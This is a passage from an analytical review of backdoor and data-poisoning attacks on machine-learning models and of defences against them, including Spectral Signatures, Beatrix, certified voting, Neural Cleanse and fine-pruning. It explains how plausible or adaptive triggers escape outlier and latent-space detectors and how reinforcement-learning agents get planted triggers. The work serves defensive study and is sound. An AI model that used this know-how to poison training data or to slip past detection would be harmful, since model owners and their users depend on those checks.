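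Real graphs contain some unusual nodes. If the detector were trained to accept these as genuine, the generator could fool it by imitating the oddest ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore train an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct the nodes, and keep as genuine examples only the typical ones, whose reconstruction error is close to the average.

Plausible triggers were less effective because the victim's model no longer had an extreme value to learn from. To compensate, DPGBA favours triggers that give all poisoned nodes similar latent representations, close to those of the target class, and it puts more weight on nodes on which the attack has so far failed. For a node that the surrogate assigns to the target class with probability p, the weight is e^(−p), or 0.41 when p is 0.9 and 0.90 when p is 0.1.

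To test whether the triggers would escape detection, Zhang and colleagues used DOMINANT, an autoencoder-based detector, and removed the 3 per cent of nodes with the largest reconstruction errors. The table gives the attack success rate before and after their removal. It also includes SBA-Gen, an older attack that generates features from the averages and standard deviations of the clean data.

| Graph | Nodes | Poisoned nodes | SBA-Gen (%) | GTA (%) | UGBA (%) | DPGBA (%) |
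|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 2,708 | 10 | 45 → 44 | 92 → 0 | 95 → 0 | 97 → 94 |
| Pubmed (citations) | 19,717 | 40 | 34 → 34 | 88 → 0 | 93 → 0 | 93 → 92 |
| Flickr (images) | 89,250 | 160 | 0 → 0 | 89 → 0 | 95 → 0 | 96 → 95 |

On a fourth graph, with 169,343 nodes, DPGBA also stayed above 90 per cent. These figures are averages over three types of graph neural network, and the attacker did not know which one the victim would use. SBA-Gen evaded the detector using only summary statistics, but its attack was weak. DPGBA needed the full training graph to combine plausibility with a high success rate.

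Poisoned nodes make up a larger share of the labelled data than of the whole graph, because only a tenth of the nodes in each graph had labels for training. On Pubmed that is about 1,970 nodes, so 40 poisoned ones add 2 per cent to the labelled data. The success rates also don't show how much of the effect comes from poisoning, since a trigger that makes a node resemble the target class might influence an unpoisoned model as well.

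The triggers may even be too typical, since their reconstruction errors lie close to the average for clean nodes, whose own errors vary more widely. A detector that removes only the nodes with the largest errors cannot detect this, but one that checked for an excess of new nodes with near-average errors might.

### Situations in a game

Reinforcement learning has no fixed training set. An agent learns by acting in an environment and receiving rewards, so its own behaviour helps to produce the data. An attacker therefore has to interfere with what the agent observes or with the rewards.

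*TrojDRL* (2019) describes an attacker who alters the observations as they pass from the environment to the agent. When the trigger is present in a targeted attack, the agent receives a reward of 1 for the attacker's chosen action and −1 for any other. Altering 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025 per cent, was enough for the attack to work. But an altered observation may be one the game could never produce.

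Ashcraft and Karra made the trigger part of the game itself. They adapted a small grid world in which the agent must reach a green square without stepping into lava. A river of lava with one gap crosses the grid, and they added a separate line of three lava squares. The trigger is present when this line forms a cross or a T with the river. The agent then gets a reward only for stepping into the lava that forms the pattern. In every other layout, the normal rewards apply.

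After 40 million frames of training, the agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 test games without the trigger and walked into the lava in 94 of 100 games with it. The attacker needed to alter only the agent's rewards, not its observations. This requires control of the training environment, which a dishonest contractor is more likely to have than someone who can only contribute data.

Knowing the distribution here means knowing which situations the environment can produce. In this experiment, though, Ashcraft and Karra made the trigger possible by adding a line of lava that the original game didn't have. An attacker who couldn't change the game would need to find a situation that is rare in normal play but easy to bring about on purpose.

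In their second example, the trigger situation is common. Several pursuers have to surround an evader, and the attacker retrains one of them with rewards for being one step away from success and a penalty for completing the capture. That pursuer learns to hover just short of its goal. However, a team must be one step away before it can surround an evader, so this trigger would occur in practically every game and the owner would soon see that something was wrong.

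Ashcraft and Karra also planted triggers that the game could not produce, such as a grey corner of the screen in Atari Boxing. The agent's average score in Boxing fell from 52 to −60 when the grey corner was present. They expect in-distribution triggers to be harder to detect because many detection methods look for anomalies, but they did not run a detector on either kind of trigger.

### Plausibility without known ranges

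A bank can write a rule that rejects 22-year-olds with 20 years in a job, and the rule gives the same answer whoever applies it. No such rule exists for an image of a cat in a hat or a sentence with an extra "really". A person has to judge whether the example is plausible, or a trained model has to score it, and different people or models can disagree. In graphs, for example, UGBA's trigger nodes passed a test based on cosine similarity but failed one based on reconstruction error.

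A defender who uses a score also has to choose a cut-off. With the 3 per cent cut-off used on Pubmed, the defender discards about 480 nodes from the training graph. The attacker added at most 120, so at least 360 of the discarded nodes are genuine even if the detector catches every trigger. Discarding fewer nodes would spare more genuine ones but let more triggers through. By contrast, a check for impossible values in a table never removes a valid row.

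The attacker can run the same kind of check as the victim, by training a detector on the victim's data or using a public language model, and revise the trigger until it passes. This works better the more closely the attacker's check matches the victim's. Gupta and colleagues found that allowing more changes per sentence made the attack more successful but the text less natural.

Games are a partial exception, because the game's program limits which situations are possible as strictly as a valid range limits the values in a table column.

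## Defences that treat poisoned data as outliers

A model owner who suspects poisoning can look for training examples that differ from the rest, delete them and train the model on what remains. This works only if the attacker's examples differ, either in their values or in the latent representations the model computes from them.

### Checks on the table itself

A range check compares each value with the lowest and highest values its column should contain. It assumes that the attacker will go outside those limits, so it misses every trigger that stays within them, including CatBack's.

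Isolation Forest picks a column at random, cuts it at a random point between the lowest and highest remaining values, and repeats this until every row is alone. Rows that need few cuts on average count as outliers. If someone added an income of $640,000 to the loan table, where incomes run from $20,000 to $60,000, a single random cut in the income column would isolate that row 94 per cent of the time. A rare combination of common values takes at least two cuts, and they have to fall in the right columns. With 12 columns, as in Adult Census Income, the first two cuts use a particular pair of columns only 1.4 per cent of the time.

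DBSCAN groups rows in crowded regions into clusters and labels the rest as noise. The user defines "crowded" by setting a radius and a minimum number of neighbours within it. As a defence, DBSCAN relies on poisoned rows lying in sparse regions.

Tajalli and colleagues ran both algorithms on tables they had poisoned with CatBack at a rate of 2 per cent. The last column below, calculated from their counts, shows how many poisoned rows a detector would find if it flagged the same number of rows at random.

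| Dataset | Detector | Poisoned rows | Found | Clean rows flagged | Found by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census Income | Isolation Forest | 520 | 0 | 520 | 10 |
| Adult Census Income | DBSCAN | 520 | 94 | 14,204 | 285 |
| Forest Cover Type | Isolation Forest | 9,296 | 0 | 9,296 | 186 |
| Forest Cover Type | DBSCAN | 9,296 | 2,123 | 63,079 | 1,304 |

Isolation Forest did worse than chance on both datasets, so it must have scored the poisoned rows as more ordinary than genuine ones. This fits CatBack's design, which favours values close to the most common one in each column. Isolation Forest had found all 6,000 poisoned malware files when the attacker chose each trigger value separately.

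DBSCAN also did worse than chance on the census data, where it labelled more than half of the genuine rows as noise. A different radius might have worked better. On the forest data, it did somewhat better than chance, flagging 23 per cent of the poisoned rows and 14 per cent of the genuine ones. But an owner who deleted the flagged rows would lose about 30 genuine rows for each poisoned row removed, and three quarters of the poisoned rows would remain.

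Tajalli and colleagues summarise these results with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged rows that are poisoned with the share of poisoned rows the detector finds. A perfect detector scores 1. They report that DBSCAN scored below 0.02 on both datasets, but the scores calculated from their counts are 0.013 for the census data and 0.057 for the forest data, which is still very low.

### When a joint measure helps

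The earlier trigger raises the loan amount and lowers the instalment by one standard deviation each. To catch it, a check that examines one column at a time would have to flag almost a third of genuine borrowers in each column.

The trigger's Mahalanobis distance d, which accounts for the correlation, is 6.3. For two columns with a Gaussian distribution, the share of genuine rows at least that far from the centre is

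e^(−d²/2) = e^(−20)

or about one in 500 million. A joint measure of this kind works when the trigger breaks a strong correlation and the table has few other columns.

The same trigger is harder to detect in a table with more columns, because the squared distances of genuine rows vary more. With k columns of Gaussian data, these distances have a mean of k and a standard deviation of √(2k). The loan trigger adds about 40 to the squared distance, which stands out in a table with 50 columns, where the standard deviation is 10. In the hospital records described earlier, with 816 values per patient, the standard deviation would be about 40, and many genuine patients would have distances as large as the poisoned ones.

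A covariance matrix also records only how pairs of columns vary together. If any two of three categories occur together as often as chance predicts, but all three never do, the matrix shows nothing unusual. The owner could count combinations of three columns, but Forest Cover Type has 24,804 sets of three columns, and many genuine rows will contain a combination found in no other row. Even a perfect check of the full joint distribution would miss a trigger that is plausible under it, such as the 60-year-old in a new job.

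The owner usually has to estimate the covariance from the poisoned table. If 2 per cent of the rows carry the loan trigger, the variance in the trigger's direction rises from 0.05 to 0.09, and the distance falls from 6.3 to about 4.6. The extra variance makes the poisoned rows harder to detect as outliers, but it is also a clue to their presence.

### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this clue to search a model's latent representations. Their method has six steps:

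1. Train a network on the whole training set, including any poison.
2. For each class, compute the latent representation R(x) of every example with that label, and subtract the class average R̄.
3. Find the direction v in which these representations vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average in that direction: ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
5. In each class, remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected.
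6. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

The method would not work on the raw loan data. After the poisoning, the variance in the trigger's direction is only 0.09. Step 3 would instead pick the direction in which loan amounts and instalments rise together, which has a variance of 1.95 and is unrelated to the attack. Tran and colleagues also found the signal too weak in raw images. They argue that a network amplifies it during training because the trigger alone is strong evidence for the target label.

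"Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" reports a test on CIFAR-10 in which pictures of planes with a one-pixel trigger were added to the training set and labelled as birds. The largest singular value, which measures the spread of the bird class's representations along the direction in which they vary most, rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. With as few as 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,000, attacks succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. After the defence removed suspected poisoned images and the network was retrained, it misclassified triggered images about as rarely as a network trained on clean data.

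The method assumes that the poisoned and clean examples in a class have clearly different average representations. Tran and colleagues prove that their approach can separate the two groups if

‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. At a share of 5 per cent, the averages have to be 11 standard deviations apart, and at 1 per cent they have to be 24 apart. The proof covers every distribution with this variance, so the method can work with smaller gaps, but it has no guarantee there.

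Tran and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the training data, the network's architecture and the training algorithm, but their attacks made little use of this knowledge. Most of the triggers were pixels or small shapes with random positions and colours.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the defence against poisoned images whose latent representations were close to those of genuine images in the target class. The defence was given the class that contained the 100 poisoned images and could flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the poisoned images, although flagging 135 images at random would have found about 15. In the best case, it found almost half.

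Spectral Signatures also requires the training data. Pleiter and colleagues point out that a dishonest contractor who trains the model will not hand over the poisoned rows. The US intelligence research programme TrojAI concentrated on inspecting finished models because many organisations acquire models without access to the data used to train them (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*).

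### Spectral Signatures on tables

Pleiter and colleagues applied the method to TabNet, using the 64 numbers that enter the network's last layer as the latent representation. In most experiments, histograms of the scores showed the poisoned rows clearly separated from the clean ones, even when the trigger consisted of the most common value in each column. Such rows pass a range check, but their other features still indicate their original class. The network therefore has to give the trigger a lot of weight to predict the attacker's label, which probably leaves a trace in the latent representation.

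On HIGGS, the scores of poisoned rows with in-bounds triggers overlapped with those of clean rows. Pleiter and colleagues attribute this to the trigger values, which already pushed clean models towards the target class. A network that can predict the target class without learning a special rule for the trigger is less likely to represent the poisoned rows differently. Detection therefore failed partly because the backdoor was weak.

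The separation on the forest data was less distinct with in-bounds triggers than with out-of-bounds ones, but still visible. Pleiter and colleagues then tested an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and matches the trigger values to those of the target class. Against this attacker, the defence failed to separate the two groups in most cases. It still separated them on the forest data, but one unpoisoned class had a similar histogram, so an owner who relied on these plots might have deleted genuine rows from the wrong class.

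These results probably overstate how well the defence works, because Pleiter and colleagues knew which rows they had poisoned and highlighted them in the histograms. An owner sees a single set of scores without that highlighting and has to decide whether a bump at one end is an attack or an unusual group of customers.

CatBack was harder to detect. Tajalli and colleagues assumed that the defender knew the poisoning rate, and reported the setting they considered least favourable to the attacker. Spectral Signatures still failed in more than 75 per cent of cases by one count in the paper, and in over 78 per cent by another. It mostly succeeded on Bank Marketing, the smallest dataset, where a reliable attack needed larger shifts, which were easier to detect.

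The deletion limit may have contributed to the failures. The defender could remove up to 1.5 times the poisoning rate, or 3 per cent. If this meant 3 per cent of each class, the defender could have removed only about 200 rows from the target class in the census data, which contained all 520 poisoned rows. Even a perfect ranking would then have left more than half of them in place. If it meant 3 per cent of the whole table, the defender could have removed every poisoned row.

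The defence also deleted genuine rows from every class, because scores in the other classes usually looked much like those in the target class. This lowered the model's accuracy on clean data.

### Beatrix and correlations inside the network

Beatrix applies the idea of a joint check to a network's internal features. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) arranges the features of an input in a matrix v, with one row per feature channel, and computes the Gram matrix

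G = v vᵀ

whose entries are products of pairs of channels. Suppose that genuine inputs in a class give two channels the values 1 and 4, or 4 and 1. The product is 4 in both cases. An input that gives both channels a value of 4 has no unusual value, but its product is 16. Beatrix also computes versions of the matrix from higher powers of v, which give more weight to strong activations. It then checks whether the result is an outlier among inputs with the same predicted class. The assumption is that a trigger will disturb these correlations, even if it leaves each internal feature within its normal range.

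In the version that Tajalli and colleagues used, the last step compares the classes by an anomaly score, J*, which measures how far each class's discrepancy score is from the median. A class is suspicious if ln(J*) exceeds 2 (a J* above 7.4). None of the 15 combinations of dataset and neural network came close to this threshold, and in most of them ln(J*) was about −0.39.

This repeated value suggests a problem with the test. The usual way to compute such a score is

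J = |x − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where x is the class's discrepancy and MAD is the median distance of all classes from the median. With only two classes, the median lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it and the MAD equals that distance. The score is then

1 / 1.4826 = 0.6745, and ln(0.6745) = −0.394

regardless of how different the classes are. Discrepancies of 2 and 15 give this result, and so do 2 and 15,000. Four of the five datasets have two classes, and 11 of their 12 results match this figure almost exactly. The twelfth was far lower, at −9.2. If Tajalli and colleagues used this formula, as the figures imply, Beatrix could not have detected *any* backdoor on those datasets.

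The results on the forest data are more informative because that dataset has seven classes. J* was 0.67, 0.96 and 1.12 for the three networks, far below the threshold of 7.4. Beatrix therefore failed on this dataset, though Tajalli and colleagues give results for only one target class and one poisoning rate.

### The objection to latent separability

Spectral Signatures and Beatrix both depend on the network representing poisoned and clean examples differently, an assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues call latent separability. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed that the assumption held for six existing attacks on images, then designed two attacks to violate it. Their attacker controls only a small part of the training data, not the training process.

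The table covers four defences that search latent representations for a separate group of examples. Each was tested on CIFAR-10 poisoned with 150 images that carried the target label, or 0.3 per cent of the training set. The figures show the share of these images that each defence removed, averaged over three runs. In a blended attack, a faint image covers the whole picture.

| Defence | BadNets patch (%) | Blended image (%) | Adaptive blended image (%) | Adaptive patches (%) |
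|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 98 | 54 | 13 | 10 |
| Activation Clustering | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCAn | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SPECTRE | 100 | 96 | 7 | 0 |

SPECTRE, the strongest of the four, removed at least 96 per cent of the poison in each of the six ordinary attacks. Against the adaptive blended attack, it removed 7 per cent, and the attack's success rate fell only from 77 to 69 per cent. The adaptive patches still succeeded 95 per cent of the time after cleaning and retraining.

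Evading the defences made the blended attack less effective. Without any defence, the adaptive version succeeded 77 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for the ordinary version. It also became much easier to detect when the number of poisoned images rose to around 1,000. When Qi and colleagues used labels showing which images were poisoned to draw the best boundary between poisoned and clean images, the two distributions were closer than in ordinary attacks but not identical. A better detector might therefore find a difference that these four missed.

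These attacks required knowledge of the defence, which is different from knowledge of the data distribution. Their triggers were artificial patches and image blends that no clean photograph contains, yet they largely escaped detection in the latent representation. The triggers in *Tabdoor* were mode values, the most common values of their features, but Spectral Signatures still separated most of the poisoned rows from the clean ones. Common trigger values get poisoned rows past checks on the data, but do not reliably hide them in the latent representation.

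*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the spectral-signature defence to models that process program code. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers test backdoor defences, describes the adaptive blended attack as stealthy in the latent representation but not in the picture itself. The reverse is true of WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the picture. An owner who checked both the data and the latent representation might catch either attack, but the review also lists Grond, an attack that is stealthy in both and in the model's parameters.

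### Projecting observations onto clean states

In reinforcement learning, a defender can filter what the agent observes instead of searching for poisoned examples. Bharti and colleagues proposed such a filter in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It relies on a safe subspace E, made up of the directions in which clean observations vary most. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) gives the projection of an observation s onto this subspace as

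Proj_E(s) = Σ (i = 1 to d) u_i u_iᵀ s

where u₁ to u_d are the d directions with the largest variance. The agent receives the projection in place of the original observation.

The guarantee applies to triggers that lie entirely in the discarded directions. If the attacker adds such a trigger δ, its projection is zero, so

Proj_E(s + δ) = Proj_E(s)

The agent receives the same input with or without the trigger, so it behaves the same way whatever rule the attacker has hidden in it. The filter also discards any genuine information in the directions it removes, so the agent can perform well only if clean observations vary little in those directions.

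Suppose an agent has two sensors that always give the same reading, between 0 and 5. The safe subspace contains every pair of equal readings. If the true readings are 3 and 3 and the attacker changes them to 8 and −2, the projection restores them to 3 and 3. If the attacker changes them to 4 and 4, the projection leaves them unchanged because they are already in the subspace. It also leaves 8 and 8 unchanged, although neither sensor ever goes above 5. The filter enforces the correlation between the sensors but not their range, so the guarantee excludes even some triggers with readings the sensors could never produce.

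In-distribution triggers are a more basic problem. The agent's environment can produce them, so a subspace that represents clean observations well has to include them. In the Breakout example, a filter that removed a particular position and speed of the ball would also hide the ball from an agent with no backdoor.

The projection may still make attacks harder, because it discards the low-variance directions, which are the best ones for triggers according to the theory of constant shifts. An attacker restricted to the remaining directions might need a larger trigger or more poisoned data. However, the theory concerns classifiers, so this would have to be tested on agents.

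### How researchers test these defences

Abad and colleagues examined 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all of them from nine leading conferences. They claim in their introduction that researchers almost never test defences against adaptive attackers, but by their own count about 58 per cent of the defences consider such attackers. The share was 67 per cent at security conferences and 55 per cent at AI conferences. Only nine of the 183 papers reported how stealthy the attacks were.

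The choice of attacks is a bigger problem for judging how these defences would fare against adversaries who know the training-data distribution. The two most common attacks, BadNets and blended images, rely on artificial triggers, so a defence that detects them may still miss a trigger made of ordinary values. None of the five most popular attacks was more recent than 2021. The range of datasets was also narrow, with over 73 per cent of the defences relying on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

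Abad and colleagues also tested Spectral Signatures on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The figures below are averages over several attacks and four types of network.

| Poisoning rate (%) | Attack success after the defence (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 41 | 54 |
| 1 | 64 | 58 |
| 5 | 80 | 55 |
| 20 | 95 | 47 |

The attacks succeeded more often at higher poisoning rates, even though the condition proved by Tran and colleagues becomes easier to meet as the poisoned share grows, which might be expected to improve the defence. Part of the rise occurs because more poison makes an attack stronger before any defence is applied. Abad and colleagues also left every defence at its default settings, which they acknowledge probably understates what some of them can do. A limit on deletions that suits a low poisoning rate would leave most of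 the poison in place at a high one.

The review's experiments cover only images. For tables, the main evidence on Spectral Signatures comes from *Tabdoor* and *CatBack*, which share three authors with the review. *Tabdoor* evaluates the defence by the shape of histograms, while *CatBack* counts the cases in which it failed. It is unclear how much harder CatBack's optimised triggers are to detect than simple mode values without knowing the share of poisoned rows the defence removes for each on the same tables and models.

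## Limits of detection, and defences that do not depend on the attacker's ignorance

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no method that searches for poisoned data can tell a trigger from a natural feature unless the owner assumes something about the data or the attack. They illustrate this with hats pasted onto photographs of cats. If they are right, a defence is only as reliable as its assumptions, and an attacker who knows the training distribution may be able to violate those assumptions.

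### Two explanations for the same table

Suppose a bank's table contains 30 applicants aged 60 with one year in the job, all of whom repaid. They may be real customers who found work with a new local employer, or an attacker may have added them. The table is identical either way, so a procedure that uses only the table must produce the same result in both cases. It will therefore either flag the rows when the customers are real or pass them when an attacker added them.

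This reasoning proves only that no procedure can detect poison from the data alone if the poisoned table could also have arisen without an attack. Khaddaj and colleagues support this claim with examples, such as the hats, and a comparison to robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data, but do not state it as a theorem. Methods in that field have guarantees because they assume that the clean data follow a known form. They may assume, for instance, that extreme values are no more common than in a Gaussian distribution, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

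The hat example illustrates the claim, but Khaddaj and colleagues did not test whether existing detectors would find the edited pictures, so it does not show that attackers can camouflage them perfectly.

The claim is also weaker for tables, because their owners usually have information beyond the rows themselves. A bank knows that no honest record combines an age of 22 with 20 years in a job. It may also know who supplied each row, or have older records that it trusts. If 60-year-olds in new jobs often defaulted in those records, 30 repayments out of 30 among such borrowers in the new data would be suspicious.

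### The strength of a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose their own assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. By "feature" they mean any yes-or-no property of an input, not just a column, such as "contains a hat" or "aged 22 with 20 years in the job".

Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with the feature when exactly k training examples have it, leaving out the example under test. The output is a margin that measures how strongly the model favours the example's label over the alternatives. The feature's strength is the gain from one more training example:

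s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

One more picture of a rare dog breed helps a model a lot with that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. Grass is a weak feature because one more picture with grass in it changes little.

If there are p poisoned examples and each training run uses a random fraction α of the data, the assumption is

s_trigger(αp) ≥ s_other(αp) + δ

for some positive δ and every other feature that occurs in p examples. Khaddaj and colleagues justify this by the attack's own success. Without poison, the model rarely gives the attacker's answer to triggered inputs, and with all the poison it usually does, so the output must rise steeply somewhere between 0 and p. If some other feature were stronger, they add, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the attacker's.

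But the output can rise steeply somewhere between 0 and p without doing so at αp. In one experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned 5 per cent of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 images. A random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and the output had stopped rising by then, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. A poisoned image had a higher estimated strength than a clean one only 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Training on 30 per cent of the data, with about 750 poisoned images, raised this to 99 per cent. Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the problem because they knew which images they had poisoned, but an owner would have to try several fractions without knowing which one worked.

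### Examples that reinforce one another

Their detector looks for a group of training examples that strongly affect the model's output on one another:

1. Train 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data.
2. For each example z, fit a linear formula that predicts the output on z from the list of examples in the training set. Each weight estimates how much one training example raises the output on z.
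3. Search for the group whose members raise the output on one another the most, compared with the effect of examples outside the group.
4. Repeat the search from many random starting points and for several group sizes, and score each example by how often it ends up in the group.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new model.

Suppose adding one poisoned row raises the output on the other poisoned rows by 0.020 on average, while adding a clean row raises it by 0.001. The trigger's estimated strength is the difference, 0.019. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that if the formulas in step 2 are accurate enough and the trigger is the strongest feature, the best group of size p consists of exactly the poisoned examples. The proof covers an exact search by someone who knows p. An exact search is too slow, so they used an approximate one, which the proof does not cover.

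They tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10, removing 10 per cent of the training set in seven cases and 20 per cent in the other. For four of these attacks, the table gives the model's accuracy on images that carry the trigger. High accuracy means that the backdoor no longer works. ISPL, a rival defence by Jin and others, assumes that training on poisoned examples does not help a model classify clean ones.

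| Attack | Poisoning rate (%) | No defence (%) | Spectral Signatures (%) | ISPL (%) | Strongest feature (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | 1.5 | 20 | 31 | 86 | 85 |
| Dirty-label | 5 | 13 | 14 | 86 | 83 |
| Clean-label | 5 | 42 | 86 | 86 | 85 |
| Clean-label, simpler version | 10 | 52 | 72 | 71 | 85 |

The strongest-feature detector kept this accuracy at or above 83 per cent in all eight cases. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. ISPL did slightly better in six of the eight cases but much worse in the last one shown. All eight cases were versions of two standard image attacks, so the experiments do not show whether the detector would find a plausible trigger such as a hat.

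### When a plausible trigger is not the strongest feature

An earlier example compared an impossible income with three common values as the trigger. Suppose that each attack used 1,000 poisoned rows. The average gain per row is then the poisoned model's approval rate for defaulters with the trigger, minus the clean model's, divided by 1,000:

impossible income: (0.99 − 0.22) / 1,000 = 0.00077

common values: (0.99 − 0.90) / 1,000 = 0.00009

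A small group of genuine customers with an unusual repayment pattern could easily have a stronger effect than the common values. The detector would then delete those customers and leave the attacker's rows. Khaddaj and colleagues are right that the stronger feature would make a better trigger, but that does not help a bank remove the poison.

Genuine rows that contain the trigger but have a different label from the poisoned rows also reduce the trigger's strength. Each poisoned row makes the model worse at classifying these genuine rows, and g(k) averages over every example that contains the trigger.

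Attackers want to avoid such rows anyway. A combination that is plausible, rare and unrelated to the target class could therefore be the strongest feature in the table even though every poisoned row looks ordinary. To defeat this detector, an attacker who knows the distribution would still have to choose values that already favour the target class, which leaves less for the backdoor to add, or spread the effect over many weak signals, as BITE does with everyday words.

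### Voting among models trained on separate data

Certified defences offer a guarantee instead of searching for poisoned examples. Khaddaj and colleagues cite a method by Levine and Feizi in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote on the prediction, and the guarantee comes from counting the votes.

Suppose that a bank divides 100,000 rows into 50 parts, trains one model on each, and goes with the majority. For one applicant, 36 models predict "defaulted" and 14 predict "repaid". A row that an attacker adds goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. After m changed votes, the count is 36 − m to 14 + m, and "defaulted" still wins if

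m < (36 − 14) / 2 = 11

Ten added rows therefore cannot change the prediction. If a row's contents determine which part it goes into, altering an existing row may move it from one part to another and affect two models, so the guarantee covers only five altered rows.

The calculation does not depend on what the rows contain. It counts every poisoned row as changing a vote, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the full joint distribution, the rule that divides the data and the design of every model, and places each poisoned row in a different part.

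However, it guarantees only that the poison did not change the prediction, which may still be wrong. If an applicant's record contains three common values that mislead clean models, 45 of the 50 models might wrongly predict "repaid". The bank could then certify that wrong answer against 19 added rows.

The method also protects against only a small number of added rows, fewer than half the number of models even when all the models agree. In the forest experiments in *Tabdoor*, TabNet learned a backdoor with an out-of-bounds value from 37 of about 372,000 training rows. Ruling out an attack of that size takes at least 75 models in full agreement, each trained on about 5,000 rows, which may well be enough for a useful model. The attack with mode values used about 3,700 rows. Ruling that out would take more than 7,400 models, each trained on about 50 rows.

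An attacker who uses common values needs more poisoned data, which puts the attack outside the guarantee. The attack might still fail, but the owner would have no proof of that.

Rare classes make the problem worse. The target class in the forest data has 6,075 training rows, which is an average of 81 per part if the data is split into 75 parts, but less than one per part if it is split into 7,400. Khaddaj and colleagues object that the method works well only if the patterns a model needs occur in many examples, and many useful patterns occur in just a few. They conclude that such defences substantially reduce accuracy and can certify it only against very few poisoned examples. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) report in *Mithridates* that RAB, another certified defence, adds noise to the inputs and needs an ensemble of 1,000 models.

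### Reconstructing the trigger

An owner who has only the finished model can try to work out the trigger from the model's behaviour. For each class, Neural Cleanse, a defence designed for images, looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to inputs from other classes. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, the method treats it as the target of a backdoor.

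Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is a smaller change than any natural way to reach the class. The poisoned tree in the loan example violates this assumption. Changing "rents" to "owns" makes it predict "repaid" for everyone, while the attacker's trigger changes both age and time in the job. Neural Cleanse would therefore find the housing column and miss the trigger. Neither class would stand out, because changing housing to "rents" is also enough to get "defaulted" for all ten genuine applicants. An attacker who knows the data can choose a trigger that requires a larger change than these natural shortcuts.

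Tajalli and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to tabular data and tested it against CatBack. All the anomaly scores were below the threshold of 2. But 23 of the 24 scores reported for the two-class datasets were between 0.66 and 0.69, for both poisoned and clean models. As with Beatrix, a score based on distance from the median is about 0.67 whenever there are only two classes. Pleiter and colleagues also note that Neural Cleanse fails on two-class problems.

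The forest data, with seven classes, provides a fairer test.

| Network | Score of the clean model | Score of the poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| SAINT | 0.67 | 1.52 |
| TabNet | 1.91 | 0.00 |

The poisoning raised the score only for SAINT, and not by enough to cross the detection threshold. The clean TabNet's score was closer to the threshold than that of any poisoned model.

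Pleiter and colleagues used brute force to search for triggers in tabular data. This is practical only when the trigger involves few columns. Lending Club has 60 numerical columns, so trying 100 values in each takes 6,000 tests. Searching for a three-column trigger would take about 34 billion tests, because there are 34,220 ways to choose the columns and a million combinations of values for each choice. CatBack can shift every column, so this approach could not reconstruct its full trigger.

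### Pruning the network

Fine-pruning is meant to remove a backdoor without identifying the trigger. The owner deletes the neurons that are least active on clean data, then trains the remaining network on clean examples. The method assumes that the backdoor relies on neurons the model can do without.

Pleiter and colleagues tested it on an FT-Transformer with a backdoor in the forest data. The trigger was a single feature.

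| | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 95.4 | 99.7 |
| After pruning | 70.2 | 1.7 |
| After further training | 92.1 | 4.2 |

The defence largely removed the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy by about three points. It required 20,000 clean rows, a fifth of them for validation. Pleiter and colleagues had to delete half of the output neurons in the network's feed-forward layers, and accuracy began to fall before the attack success rate did. They suggest that the backdoor and the ordinary predictions may use the same neurons. They could stop pruning at the right moment because they knew the trigger and could measure the attack success rate, whereas an owner without the trigger would see only the fall in accuracy.

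The method was less reliable against CatBack. Tajalli and colleagues deleted up to 90 per cent of the neurons in the same kind of layer and retrained the network for five passes through the data. They tested this on their usual five datasets and a poker dataset with ten classes. These are the attack success rates after the defence.

| Dataset | FT-Transformer (%) | SAINT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Census Income | 25 | 84 |
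| Bank Marketing | 23 | 100 |
| Credit Card Fraud | 0.2 | 91 |
| Forest Cover Type | 99 | 66 |
| HIGGS | 64 | 78 |
| Poker | 75 | 66 |

In the first three rows, the defence appears to have completely removed the backdoor from the FT-Transformer. The target classes make up 24, 47 and 0.2 per cent of those datasets, so a model that ignored the trigger would produce similar or higher figures. Tajalli and colleagues suspect that a simple two-class task leaves the backdoor in a few neurons, while a harder task involves many more.

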